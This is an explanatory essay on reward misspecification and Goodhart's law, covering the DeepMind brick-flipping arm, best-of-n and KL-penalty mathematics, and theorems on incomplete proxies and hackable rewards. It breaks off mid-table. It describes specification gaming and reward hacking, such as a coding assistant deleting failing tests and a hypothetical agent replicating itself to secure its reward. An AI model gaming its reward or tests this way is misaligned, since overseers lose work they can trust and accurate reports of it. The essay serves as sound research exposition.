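# How optimisation pressure exposes flaws in reward specifications, and what goes unnoticed without it

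## Rewards, proxies and optimisation pressure

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score comes from a measure of success that people wrote down or taught to another program, and that measure seldom matches what they want in every situation. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that anyone who starts a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure of the purpose they put into it. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) pairs this warning with the story of King Midas. AI safety researchers now make the more specific claims that strong optimisation finds the cases where the measure differs from what people want, and that without strong optimisation people have trouble noticing those cases in advance.

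In one small example, a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes the set-up. The program that controls the arm is called the agent. Twenty times a second, it reads the joint angles and brick positions and sets the speed of nine joints in the arm and fingers. The agent's policy, here a neural network, is the rule that turns each reading into a movement. An attempt lasts 7.5 seconds, and at each step the agent receives a reward, which is a number.

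The obvious reward, one point for stacking the bricks and nothing otherwise, failed completely. An arm that moves at random almost never grasps a brick and then stacks it, so the agent had no successes to learn from. The team added smaller rewards for progress, giving 0.125 for reaching the brick and 0.25 for lifting it, and kept the reward of 1 for the finished stack. Practitioners call this reward shaping, and it can change which behaviour earns the most, as it did in a boat-racing game where the agent circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing the race.

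While the team was still designing these rewards, the arm began flipping the brick over. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) explains that the designers had rewarded the height of the red brick's bottom face. Flipping the brick raised that face a full brick's height off the table, which was easier than picking the brick up and placing it on the blue one. Popov and colleagues attribute the mistake to the grasping part of the reward, which used "the wrong reference point on the brick". Their published grasping reward is given when the brick is at least 3 cm above the table, "which is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". That assumption can fail if the height is measured from the wrong point on the brick.

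The designers wanted a red brick sitting on a blue one. This is the intended objective, also called the true reward. The proxy reward is the score that training raised instead. An upside-down brick is a corner case, a situation the designers had not considered, in which the proxy reward and the intended objective differ.

The agent learned the flip by trial and error, without anyone programming it. In training, it adds random noise to its movements so that it keeps trying slightly different things. At some point a nudge tips a brick, the score goes up, and the algorithm adjusts the network to make that nudge more likely. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ is a number a little below one that makes later rewards count for less. The sum includes neither the intended objective nor a list of permitted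 behaviours. Without such a list, the agent can find unwanted solutions like the flip, but also good ones that people didn't expect. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the same freedom produced the famous 37th move with which the program AlphaGo surprised expert Go players.

The flip was one of several surprises. In another, the agent held the brick without stacking it, because stacking meant losing the grasping reward before receiving the stacking reward. These failures did no harm. The team noticed them, and its trained policies later completed the stack from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions.

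### Gaming, hacking and Goodhart's law

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The specification is whatever defines success for the system. It may be a reward function like the one for the arm, a suite of tests for computer code, a set of written instructions, or a reward model, which is a second program trained on human judgements to predict which outputs people prefer. People can game specifications too. A student who copies a classmate's homework can satisfy the specification "hand in correct answers" without learning the material.

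Reward hacking is specification gaming that exploits a flaw in the reward or in how it is measured. The brick flip is an example of both. A coding assistant that is told to make failing tests pass and deletes them instead has gamed a written specification, whether or not a reward was involved.

Usage in the literature is loose, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats specification gaming and several neighbouring terms as synonyms or near relatives of reward hacking. Its formal definition is still useful. Given a true reward r* and a proxy r̃, the proxy is misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the order of preference that r* gives. Doubling every score preserves that order, but scoring a flipped brick above a brick halfway to its proper place reverses it.

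Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. Around 1970, the British economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, helped to estimate how much money people hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable. According to *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997), the Bank used his work as one argument for lifting its direct controls on lending, because if the relationship held, interest rates alone could control the quantity of money. The new policy took effect in 1971. In 1972 and 1973, broad money, the measure the Bank had preferred as its guide, grew far faster than the relationship predicted.

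Goodhart's own explanation is that banks, free to compete, offered so much better interest on deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by redepositing their loans. Critics blamed lax monetary policy instead. Goodhart was intrigued that the relationship for a narrower measure of money went on working, and that in most developed countries the relationship that broke down worst was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen. He put the observation into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference in Australia in 1975. Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart* quotes the paper, in which he wrote that any pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when someone uses it as a means of control. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's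 *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), which is about the auditing of British universities.

Goodhart's law describes a relationship between a measure and a goal, whereas specification gaming is something a system does. The money supply statistic changed its meaning even though British banks were pursuing profit and nobody was scoring them on it. Writers on AI have since distinguished four kinds of Goodhart effect, at least one of which can arise simply from noise in the measure. The law also does not specify how much optimisation pressure a measure can withstand before it stops being useful, which is most of the problem for a reward designer.

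### How to raise the pressure, and how to measure it

Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process favours high-scoring behaviour. Training for longer is the simplest way to raise it, but the number of network updates per step also matters. Popov and colleagues varied this number while training an arm to stack a brick already in its gripper. One update per step produced no visible progress in a million steps, while forty produced the first successful policies after about 200,000. The physical experience was of the same kind in both cases, but the algorithm learned far more from it with forty updates. With only one update per step, training might well have failed to expose a misplaced reference point, although the paper does not test this.

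Drawing more samples also raises optimisation pressure, even without training. In best-of-n sampling, a model produces n outputs and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. When n = 16, the output it keeps is, on average, at about the 94th percentile of the model's ordinary outputs, ranked by proxy reward.

A more capable model or algorithm raises the optimisation pressure because it can carry out plans that a weaker one could not complete. Krakovna and colleagues argue that even when the specification is only slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one. A weaker algorithm misses that solution and so stays closer to what the designer wanted. They offer no measurements to support this, but if they are right, the same reward can work for one model and fail for a more capable one. Widening the range of available actions has a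 similar effect, since an arm that could only slide bricks along the table could not have exploited the reward by flipping one.

Researchers often want a single number for how far the optimisation has gone, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the trained policy and the one it started from. For each possible output y, take the logarithm of the ratio between its new probability and its old one, then average these logarithms using the new probabilities:

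KL = Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

where π is the trained policy and π₀ the starting one. If training has changed nothing, every ratio is one and the divergence is zero. If a model used to give a particular answer 1% of the time and now always gives it, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 in natural units.

Best-of-n sampling can be measured on the same scale. If no two draws tie, the divergence between the best of n draws and a single ordinary draw is log n − (n − 1)/n for any proxy. This is about 1.8 for 16 samples and 4.5 for 256. Each doubling of n adds at most about 0.7, and this slow growth is one reason sampling is considered a fairly gentle form of optimisation.

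Language model training also uses KL divergence as a penalty. Wang and colleagues give the standard objective as the average score from the reward model minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. The penalty exists largely to prevent overoptimisation, which means optimising the proxy past the point where the intended objective starts to fall.

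KL divergence is an imperfect measure of optimisation pressure. It shows how far behaviour has moved from the starting policy, but not whether behaviour has improved. Because it is calculated relative to that policy, it also captures little of the pressure that comes from starting with a more capable model.

### Two claims that can come apart

The first claim is that strong optimisation finds corner cases in an imperfect specification. The second is that the same flaws are harder to notice in advance without strong optimisation. Either claim may be true of a given flaw without the other, because the first concerns what an optimiser does with a flawed reward and the second concerns what people can see beforehand. People tend to assert the two together, and the brick flip seems to support both.

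Training exposed the flip, so the first claim holds here, but a careful reader of the original reward could quite possibly have found it too. Krakovna and colleagues list what a fuller specification would have included: the top face of the red brick must be above its bottom face, and the bottom face must line up with the top of the blue brick. Someone who asked how else the bottom face could get off the table might have thought of the flip in a minute. Hindsight makes this look easier than it was, though, and Krakovna and colleagues say such criteria are easy to miss.

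Van Roy's lecture notes give a cleaner example that involves no training. An agent moves from a common state with reward 0 to a staging post with reward −1 per step, then to a goal with a large reward M, and then back to the common state. Suppose M is 1,000 and the agent takes 100 steps on average to leave the common state. A round trip then takes about 102 steps and earns a total reward of 999, a little under 10 per step. Now suppose the designer gives the staging post a proxy reward of M/20, or 50, because it leads to the goal. Staying there for ever earns 50 per step on the proxy, while the round trip earns roughly 10. The policy that maximises the proxy therefore stays at the staging post, where its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest average possible.

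Van Roy states the general result as a theorem. When the reward for the goal is high enough and leaving the common state takes long enough, even a slight confusion of this sort makes the best policy under the proxy the worst under the true reward. The flaw is severe and a perfect optimiser would certainly expose it, but it can also be found with pencil and paper. In practice, an agent learning the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from human preferences got stuck at the top of a ladder on the way to a key, which Van Roy attributes to the same confusion of a step towards the goal with the goal itself. Such a flaw is harder to find by hand in a video game than in an example with three states.

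The second claim can also hold when the first fails, because an optimiser finds only what its exploration reaches. With the stacking reward alone, the simulated arm never found even the behaviour its designers wanted, and it would have been just as unlikely to find an exploit that was equally hard to reach by chance. If that exploit were also hard to spot on paper, the specification would have a latent flaw, an error that the behaviour so far has not revealed.

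Even when optimisation pressure leads a policy to exploit a flaw in the reward, someone has to watch the arm to notice. A policy that flips the brick collects its reward just as one that lifts it does, and the two may look much the same on a plot of reward against training time.

Because of these differences, each kind of evidence supports different conclusions. Mathematical theory can prove that a maximiser must end up where the score is wrong, given assumptions that real rewards may or may not meet. Case reports establish that a failure happened, but they can't show how often failures happen, because people write up striking failures and rarely write up rewards that worked. Experiments that vary only the optimisation pressure are the best test of the first claim. They need a true reward for comparison, which usually means that the experimenters built the flaw themselves or knew where to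 look, so they are a poor test of whether anyone would have noticed it unaided. Tests of frontier language models are more realistic but less controlled, since outsiders seldom know how much a model was optimised or against what reward.

The second claim, that weak optimisation leaves flaws hidden, is harder to study because people can't report flaws they haven't noticed. There are arguments for why it should be true, but the most direct evidence comes from deliberate searches, in which people or programs look for flaws in a specification before deployment. The claim is weaker for a given kind of flaw if a search without strong optimisation finds flaws that training would later have exploited, and stronger if competent reviewers approve a specification and training then exploits a flaw they missed.

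## Theory: why choosing the highest score favours errors in the score

The mathematical case for the first claim needs no agent and no training run, only a choice among scored outputs. Write the proxy reward of each output as

U = V + E

where V is the output's value under the intended objective and E is the error in the score, which is positive when the score is too generous. An output can reach a high U through a high V, a high E or some of each. A program that keeps the output with the highest U sees only the sum, so it favours large positive errors along with real value.

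The share of error in the winning score depends on how much V and E each vary. Suppose they are independent and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The best of 100 outputs then scores about 3.5 on average, and the best of 10,000 about 5.4. In both cases, half of that score is error on average. If the standard deviation of the errors is instead three times that of the values, error makes up nine tenths of the winning score on average. In all these cases the scorer's errors average zero over all outputs, so the bias in the winning score comes entirely from picking the highest one.

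*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that an error that is the same for every output does no harm, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. A reward can therefore score every output wrongly and still be safe to maximise, though one that is wrong about only a few outputs can be unsafe.

### A flaw that turns up once in 10,000 outputs

Suppose a language model produces a particular flawed output once in every 10,000 attempts on average, and the scorer gives that output its highest score. Best-of-n returns the flawed output if it appears at least once in n draws, and the probability of that is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. With the same model and scorer, this probability is about 1% for 100 draws, 63% for 10,000, and over 99.99% for 100,000. Someone reading the model's outputs at random would have to read about 7,000 of them for an even chance of seeing the flaw.

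Training leads to the same place. The standard objective for language models, with its KL penalty weighted by β, has an exact solution. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one output to another cannot raise the objective. The move gains the difference between the two rewards and costs β times the difference between the two values of log[π(y)/π₀(y)]. The gain and the cost must balance for every pair of outputs, which gives

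π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(U(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Training, if it worked perfectly, would multiply each output's starting probability by exp(U/β) and then rescale.

If the flawed output scores one unit more than all the others, which are tied, its probability at β = 1 rises from 0.01% to about 0.03%, which hardly anyone would notice. At β = 0.2 it is about 1.5%, at β = 0.1 it is 69%, and at β = 0.05 it is over 99.99%. A policy that always produced the flawed output would have a KL divergence of log 10,000, or about 9.2, and so a penalty of 9.2β. The extra unit of reward outweighs that penalty once β falls below roughly 0.11, which is why the probability jumps around there. Making the flaw rarer helps surprisingly little. If it turned up once in a million attempts instead of once in 10,000, the threshold would only fall from 0.11 to 0.07.

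Since U = V + E, the multiplier in the formula is exp(V/β) times exp(E/β), so a unit of error raises an output's probability exactly as much as a unit of value does. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) makes a similar split for language models, dividing the learned reward into true acceptability and a spurious feature that people happened to reward when they compared outputs. As the penalty weakens, the spurious part can dominate. The danger is greatest when the feature accompanied good outputs in the comparison data but does not accompany them in use.

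Both calculations assume that the optimiser can reach the flaw. Best-of-n can only return outputs the model already produces, and multiplying a starting probability of zero still gives zero. This offers little protection with language models because, as Wahi notes, a standard model gives some positive probability to every permitted sequence of words. In practice, exploration is the limit, as it was for the robot arm. Training may never sample an output with a probability of one in a billion, even if the formula puts nearly all the final probability on it.

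### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Ordinary noise and a rare exploit are different problems. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of Goodhart effect by what breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. The scheme comes from Scott Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which illustrates all four with examples from basketball.

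Regressional Goodhart is the selection for noise in the bell-curve example. Height helps in basketball, but a random person seven feet tall would probably play worse than the best player, who is only 6 ft 3. In extremal Goodhart, the proxy reaches such unusual values that its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 ft 11, needed leg braces to walk. In causal Goodhart, someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal, like a person who wants to be taller and takes up basketball because good players are tall. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent exploits the measure for its own aims. For example, players who want to be picked will lie about their height if coaches choose by height.

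Regressional effects are the mildest. *Goodhart Taxonomy* points out that when noise is the only problem, the option with the highest score is still the best choice. It will be worse than its score suggests, but options with lower scores would be worse still on average. In the bell-curve example, the best of 10,000 outputs has a true value of about 2.7, compared with 1.8 for the best of 100. The outcome is worse with other kinds of noise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that it depends on how often very large errors occur. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* questions whether regressional effects belong under Goodhart's law. The objection is reasonable because the relationship between score and value never changes in the bell-curve example.

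The relationship does change in extremal Goodhart. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives an example with two positively correlated quantities, U and V, where only combinations inside a large circle around zero are possible. If someone draws a few points and keeps the one with the highest U, its V will tend to be high too. With more draws, both improve for a while. With enough draws, though, the chosen point lies close to where the circle allows the largest U. Despite the correlation, V is near zero there because the circle allows no other values.

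Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. People may have fitted too simple a rule to a narrow range of cases. A reward model can predict human judgements of ordinary outputs very well with a rule that leaves out several small terms, and selection then favours outputs for which those terms are large. Alternatively, the relationship may change at the extreme, as with a wind gauge that gives low readings once the wind exceeds its design limit. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that extremal effects are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because behaviour changes sharply as a system is scaled up. This gives some support to the second claim, since data from ordinary outputs may contain no sign of the change.

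*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example of a causal effect in a reward model. Informative answers are both longer and better, so the reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality. Selection then produces longer answers that are no more informative. The paper measures how true reward changes as optimisation increases. According to the paper, these results probably do not capture adversarial effects, because the models tested were too weak to manipulate the scorer, and they may not carry over to models that can.

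The flaw that appears once in 10,000 outputs is an extremal effect as long as the model only finds it by chance. It would become adversarial if a model, or a person using one, worked out what the scorer overrates and aimed for it. The flaw's low starting probability would then offer no protection, because the outputs would no longer be random draws.

### Small errors under strong search

Garrabrant generalises the point in *Optimization Amplifies*, arguing that any search for extremes turns small probabilities into large ones, whether or not there is an adversary. A number drawn from a standard normal distribution has about a 0.003% chance of exceeding 4, but the largest of a million such numbers is almost certain to exceed 4. Garrabrant gives the chance for a single number as about 0.006%, which is the chance of it being more than 4 away from zero in either direction.

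In his other example, which is about small mistakes in the target, you draw numbers evenly between 0 and 1 and keep the one furthest from .499. The top of the range is .501 away from the target and the bottom is .499 away, so numbers near 1 have a slight advantage. The winner comes from the top end about 51% of the time with ten draws, 93% with 1,000, and practically 100% with 10,000. If the target is .501 instead, the winner of 10,000 draws is almost always near 0. A designer who set the target wrong by .002 would therefore see almost no difference after ten draws, but the opposite result after 10,000.

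Garrabrant concludes that strong optimisation requires a mathematician's precision. Experiments are good at distinguishing a probability of 0.01% from one of 99.99%, but poor at distinguishing 99.99% from 100%, and under strong search that last difference can decide the outcome. The model in the worked example behaves properly 99.99% of the time, which is reliable enough for someone who takes one output at a time but not for someone who keeps the highest-scoring of 100,000. Garrabrant wants the kind of formal understanding that people have of steam engines and rockets, rather than certainty that an AI system will be safe, which he considers an impossible standard.

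A commenter on the post objected that this is not true of optimisation in general. The commenter argued that pathological cases matter only if they are optimal or if someone can exploit a system that ignores them, which depends on the problem. Otherwise, the optimiser won't select them and studying them wastes effort. The commenter's example was that rocket engineers can ignore gravitational waves.

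The objection is correct, as a small change to the worked example shows. The flawed output still appears once in every 10,000 attempts, but it now scores just below a sound output that appears once in every 1,000. Best-of-n therefore returns the flawed output only if it appears and the sound one does not. The probability of this peaks at about 3.5%, at around 950 draws, and falls to 0.003% by 10,000 draws. The flawed output is as bad as before, and the scorer may overrate it almost as much, but strong search avoids it, so optimising harder would not reveal the flaw.

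Wahi gives a fuller example with five possible outputs and two faulty scorers. The first scorer gives its top mark to a nearly worthless output that the model produces 0.5% of the time, and it also overrates another uncommon output. By his figures, keeping the best of eight draws under this scorer raises the average true reward from 0.31 to 0.68, but further draws eventually do damage because the nearly worthless output turns up more often. The second scorer overrates a worthless output that makes up half of everything the model produces, and the best of eight draws under this scorer is that output more than 99% of the time. Since eight draws are close to ideal with the first scorer but close to disastrous with the second, the expected harm can't be predicted from optimisation pressure, or from distance from the starting policy, without also knowing where the errors are.

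To support the first claim, we therefore need a reason to expect errors near the top of the ranking. Repeated small rewards can put them there, as at Van Roy's staging post. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) also analyses this problem. A more general reason is that designers leave things out of the reward specification.

### Why omitted variables go to extremes

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who argues that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, an optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may strongly dislike the result. This does not always happen, because an optimiser has no reason to push a variable in any direction if the variable has no connection to the score. A variable goes to an extreme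 when changing it frees up something that raises the score, such as time, money or material.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, called a similar idea edge instantiation. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* illustrates it with the researcher Bill Hibbard's proposal to use pictures of smiling faces to teach AI systems the goal of making people smile. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough system would fill all the space it could reach with molecule-sized smiley faces. The score counts faces regardless of size, and smaller faces use less material, so a system maximising the score would make the smallest faces it could.

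Yudkowsky also expected simple repairs to fail, because each repair removes one extreme solution and the new maximum is another extreme. Suppose a designer tells an agent to fill a cauldron, which takes four buckets of water, and the agent floods the building because more water earns more reward. The designer adds a rule that the agent may not move more than 50 kilograms, and the agent builds other machines to move the water. The designer then tries a reward of 1 for at least four buckets and 0 for anything less, so that extra water earns nothing. The agent can still raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building copies of itself to keep refilling the cauldron in case something goes wrong.

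This hypothesis concerns agents that search a much larger space of plans than people can, and its support consists of thought experiments. It also assumes that human values are too complicated to write down in full. In the worked example, repairing the flaw means lowering one score, and the repair succeeds if the next output in the ranking is sound. Yudkowsky expects that, for a sufficiently capable agent, the next output would usually rank highly because of another flaw. The selection argument does not establish whether he is right.

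*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of Russell's remark. In its model, L numbers describe the state of the world, one for each attribute a person cares about, and the person's utility increases with every attribute. The attributes compete for resources because a cost function also increases with each of them, and only states whose cost is within a fixed limit are possible. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a fixed proxy that covers fewer than L attributes and increases with each one it covers. The robot then changes the world little by little and always ends up making the proxy as high as possible.

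Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were above that value, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. This would raise the score, so the state could not have been final.

One example of the model is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and their utility is the sum of the four. Attention and space on the page are limited, so the squares of the four numbers cannot add up to more than 100. The designers leave diversity and well-being out of the proxy because these are hard to measure.

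Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 2 each, diversity and well-being start at 6 each, nothing can fall below zero, and the proxy is revenue plus engagement. Utility starts at 16. At first the robot can raise revenue and engagement without lowering the other two, so every gain in the proxy is also a gain in utility. After that, it has to trade away diversity and well-being. If it reduces them evenly, utility keeps rising until it reaches its maximum of 20, with all four attributes at 5. The proxy can still rise from there, so the robot continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are zero. Utility is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

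The drop from 16 to 14.1 is small, but the second theorem is about losses without limit. For any level of utility, however low, the robot will eventually push utility to that level or below, whichever incomplete proxy the person chose, provided that the floor of a missing attribute is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this holds exactly when the problem satisfies a condition called compactness, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level. Diminishing returns can produce this situation. Extra revenue matters less and less to the designers, so a trade that was once worth making eventually does more harm than good, but the robot keeps making it.

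Neth objects that the conclusion depends heavily on those low floors. He gives an example with two attributes, x and y, where utility is x + y, neither can fall below zero, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ cannot exceed 20. A robot that maximises x alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. Utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if both attributes started at 3, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if both started at 2, even though the proxy ignores y and y has fallen to its minimum. The example satisfies compactness from either starting point.

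Neth's other objection is that compactness rules out any utility function with a worst possible value. This requirement seems odd, since a bad proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. He suggests a condition he calls Actual Balance, which requires that some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum today, and that every possible world with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Under this condition, complete optimisation of the proxy must leave people worse off than they were. In his example, the condition holds when both attributes start at 3 and fails when they start at 2.

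This condition is more useful to a reward designer because it can be applied to a particular omission. The designer can ask whether losing all of what was omitted would be worse than the present, whatever came in exchange. The answer is arguably yes for the well-being of a website's community, but probably no for many details that a reward function leaves out, such as the exact route a robot arm takes to a brick.

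Harm is also no longer guaranteed if people can intervene. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a robot with an incomplete proxy can improve matters if it holds the missing attributes constant. They show the same for a robot whose owner keeps updating the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the time, as long as the robot works slowly enough and does not waste resources. Neth replies that the owner would then have to measure each attribute and how much it matters, but designers usually leave an attribute out because they can't measure it.

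## Theory: when more optimisation helps, stops helping or does harm

A proxy that is nearly right about every policy is safe to maximise at any strength. Write V(π) for the value of a policy π under the intended objective and U(π) for its value under the proxy, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε. Let π* be the best policy under the intended objective and π̂ the policy with the highest proxy value. Then:

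- V(π̂) ≥ U(π̂) − ε, because the proxy overrates π̂ by at most ε.
- U(π̂) ≥ U(π*), because π̂ has the highest proxy value.
- U(π*) ≥ V(π*) − ε, because the proxy underrates π* by at most ε.

Chaining the three lines gives V(π̂) ≥ V(π*) − 2ε. If ε is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, even a perfect optimiser loses at most 0.02.

The proof requires the error to be small for every policy, so a small average error is not enough. A scorer that overrates only one output in 10,000, like the one in the previous section, can have a tiny average error, but a maximiser still picks that output.

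Designers usually know even less than the average error. They know how well the score matches quality on behaviour they have tested. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out what that knowledge is worth. They assume that proxy and true reward have a correlation of r over the behaviour of some reference policy. Where the reference policy never goes, the correlation puts no limit on the true reward, which could be arbitrarily bad. If the new policy stays within the region that the reference policy visits, its gain in true reward is at least

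r·u − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − u²)

where u is the gain in proxy reward and χ² measures how far the policy has moved. Both gains are in standard deviations. For a policy that keeps only the top fraction p of the reference policy's behaviour, χ² is 1/p − 1.

Most designers would be pleased with a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and true reward. In a one-step problem with that correlation and normally distributed proxy rewards, keeping the top half by proxy reward guarantees a gain in true reward of at least 0.46 standard deviations, and keeping the top tenth guarantees at least 0.52. For the top 3%, the formula gives a lower bound of −0.23, so the new policy could be worse than the one it replaced, though it may well be better.

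### Hackable pairs of rewards

Perhaps a proxy does not need accurate scores as long as it ranks policies correctly. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

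Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable. Any policy with a higher proxy return cleans at least one more of the two rewarded rooms and loses at most the kitchen, so the owner is never worse off. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which is worth more to the owner.

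This assumes that the robot either always cleans a room or never does. If it can choose at random whether to clean a room, the two-room proxy becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic, one day in ten, earns more from the proxy than cleaning only the kitchen every day, but is worth a tenth as much to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. A policy's expected return is found by counting how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less, then multiplying each count by its reward and adding the results. The counts can be treated as a point in space and the reward as a direction. If two rewards point in different directions and there is room to move every way around a point, some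 small move raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. Keeping only policies that do well on the proxy does not prevent this, since there is still room to move among them.

A finite set of policies may leave no such room, as with the robot's eight fixed cleaning plans. Skalse and colleagues prove that in the finite case there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward can only rank the policies in one order, reverse that order or tie them all. Neither version of the theorem helps a designer tell whether a particular proxy is unhackable.

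A proxy can also be hackable even when maximising it produces the right policy. For example, a proxy that gives a reward of 1 for cleaning the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0.99 for the kitchen is hackable over stochastic policies, yet the policy that maximises it cleans the whole house. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative, and chose it because training often stops short of the best policy and sometimes improves in sudden jumps, so nobody can be sure which policy it will end with. Unhackability would cover every step of the search, including the end point of a perfect search, which is all the 2ε bound covers.

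### Why true reward rises and then falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses the same geometry to explain why the true reward often improves for a while and then gets worse. The paper studies Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The visit counts of all possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat sides, and training moves the current policy's visit counts through it.

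A two-dimensional version shows the mechanism. A robot has three hours to clean. Each unit of attic floor takes one hour and each unit of kitchen floor takes two. The owner cares only about the kitchen, so the true reward is the number of kitchen units cleaned, but the proxy counts attic and kitchen units equally. The robot starts with an empty plan and always changes it in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. It therefore adds attic and kitchen at the same rate until the plan has one unit of each, which takes all three hours. The proxy is then 2 and the true reward is 1. The robot can now raise the proxy only by replacing kitchen floor with attic floor, because each kitchen unit it drops frees enough time for two attic units. It ends with three units of attic and no kitchen, for a proxy of 3 and a true reward of 0.

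Before the time ran out, the robot could follow the proxy's direction, which also pointed partly towards the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues measure the quality of a proxy by the angle between its direction and the true reward's, which is 45 degrees here. If the angle is below 90 degrees and training starts away from the sides of the polytope, the first stretch of training is certain to increase the true reward. At a side, the path has to turn, and the new direction may lead away from the true reward. In larger problems the path turns many times, and this can happen at each turn. The robot's decline involves no diminishing returns, unlike the website example in the previous section.

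To find out how common the pattern is, Karwowski and colleagues generated small artificial environments, such as grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. They blended pairs of random rewards to produce proxies at various angles from the true reward, then optimised each proxy at increasing pressure. The true reward ended below an earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments. This percentage includes drops of any size, and the rewards were randomly generated, so it is not an estimate for rewards that people design. About four fifths of the experiments had no such drop, which shows that a wrong proxy often does no late damage even when a near-perfect optimiser pursues it.

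The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop training. On a path of steepest ascent, the proxy gained per unit of distance never increases. If the designer is sure the angle between the rewards is at most θ, training should stop once the gain per unit falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. The robot gains 1.41 per unit on the first stretch and 0.45 on the second. With θ at 45 degrees, the cut-off is 1, so training stops at the turn, where the true reward peaks. A designer who wrongly believes the angle is at most 10 degrees gets a cut-off of 0.25, so training continues until the robot abandons the kitchen.

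Stopping early can also lose reward. If the owner did value both rooms equally, stopping at the turn would leave two units of clean floor instead of three. In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend it for cases where avoiding the drop is essential. They suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward, which is possible only if experts can judge the relevant behaviour.

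### Light and heavy tails

Selection without training can produce a similar rise and fall. As before, let U = V + E, where E is the scorer's error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the correlation between U and V among the few options with the highest scores. In their weak version of Goodhart's law, this correlation goes to zero and selecting harder is useless, while in the strong version it turns negative and selecting harder does harm. Which version applies depends largely on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly larger errors become rare. A tail is light if the probability of larger errors falls at least as fast as some exponential, and heavy if it falls more slowly than every exponential.

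Suppose that V is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and compare two scorers whose errors are independent of V and average 0.1. The light-tailed scorer's errors are exponential, so the chance of an error above x is e^(−10x). The heavy-tailed scorer's errors follow a power law, and for x above 1/15 the chance is 1/(15x)³. The average true value of the outputs that survive selection is then:

| Outputs kept | Light-tailed error | Heavy-tailed error |
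|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Top 5% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
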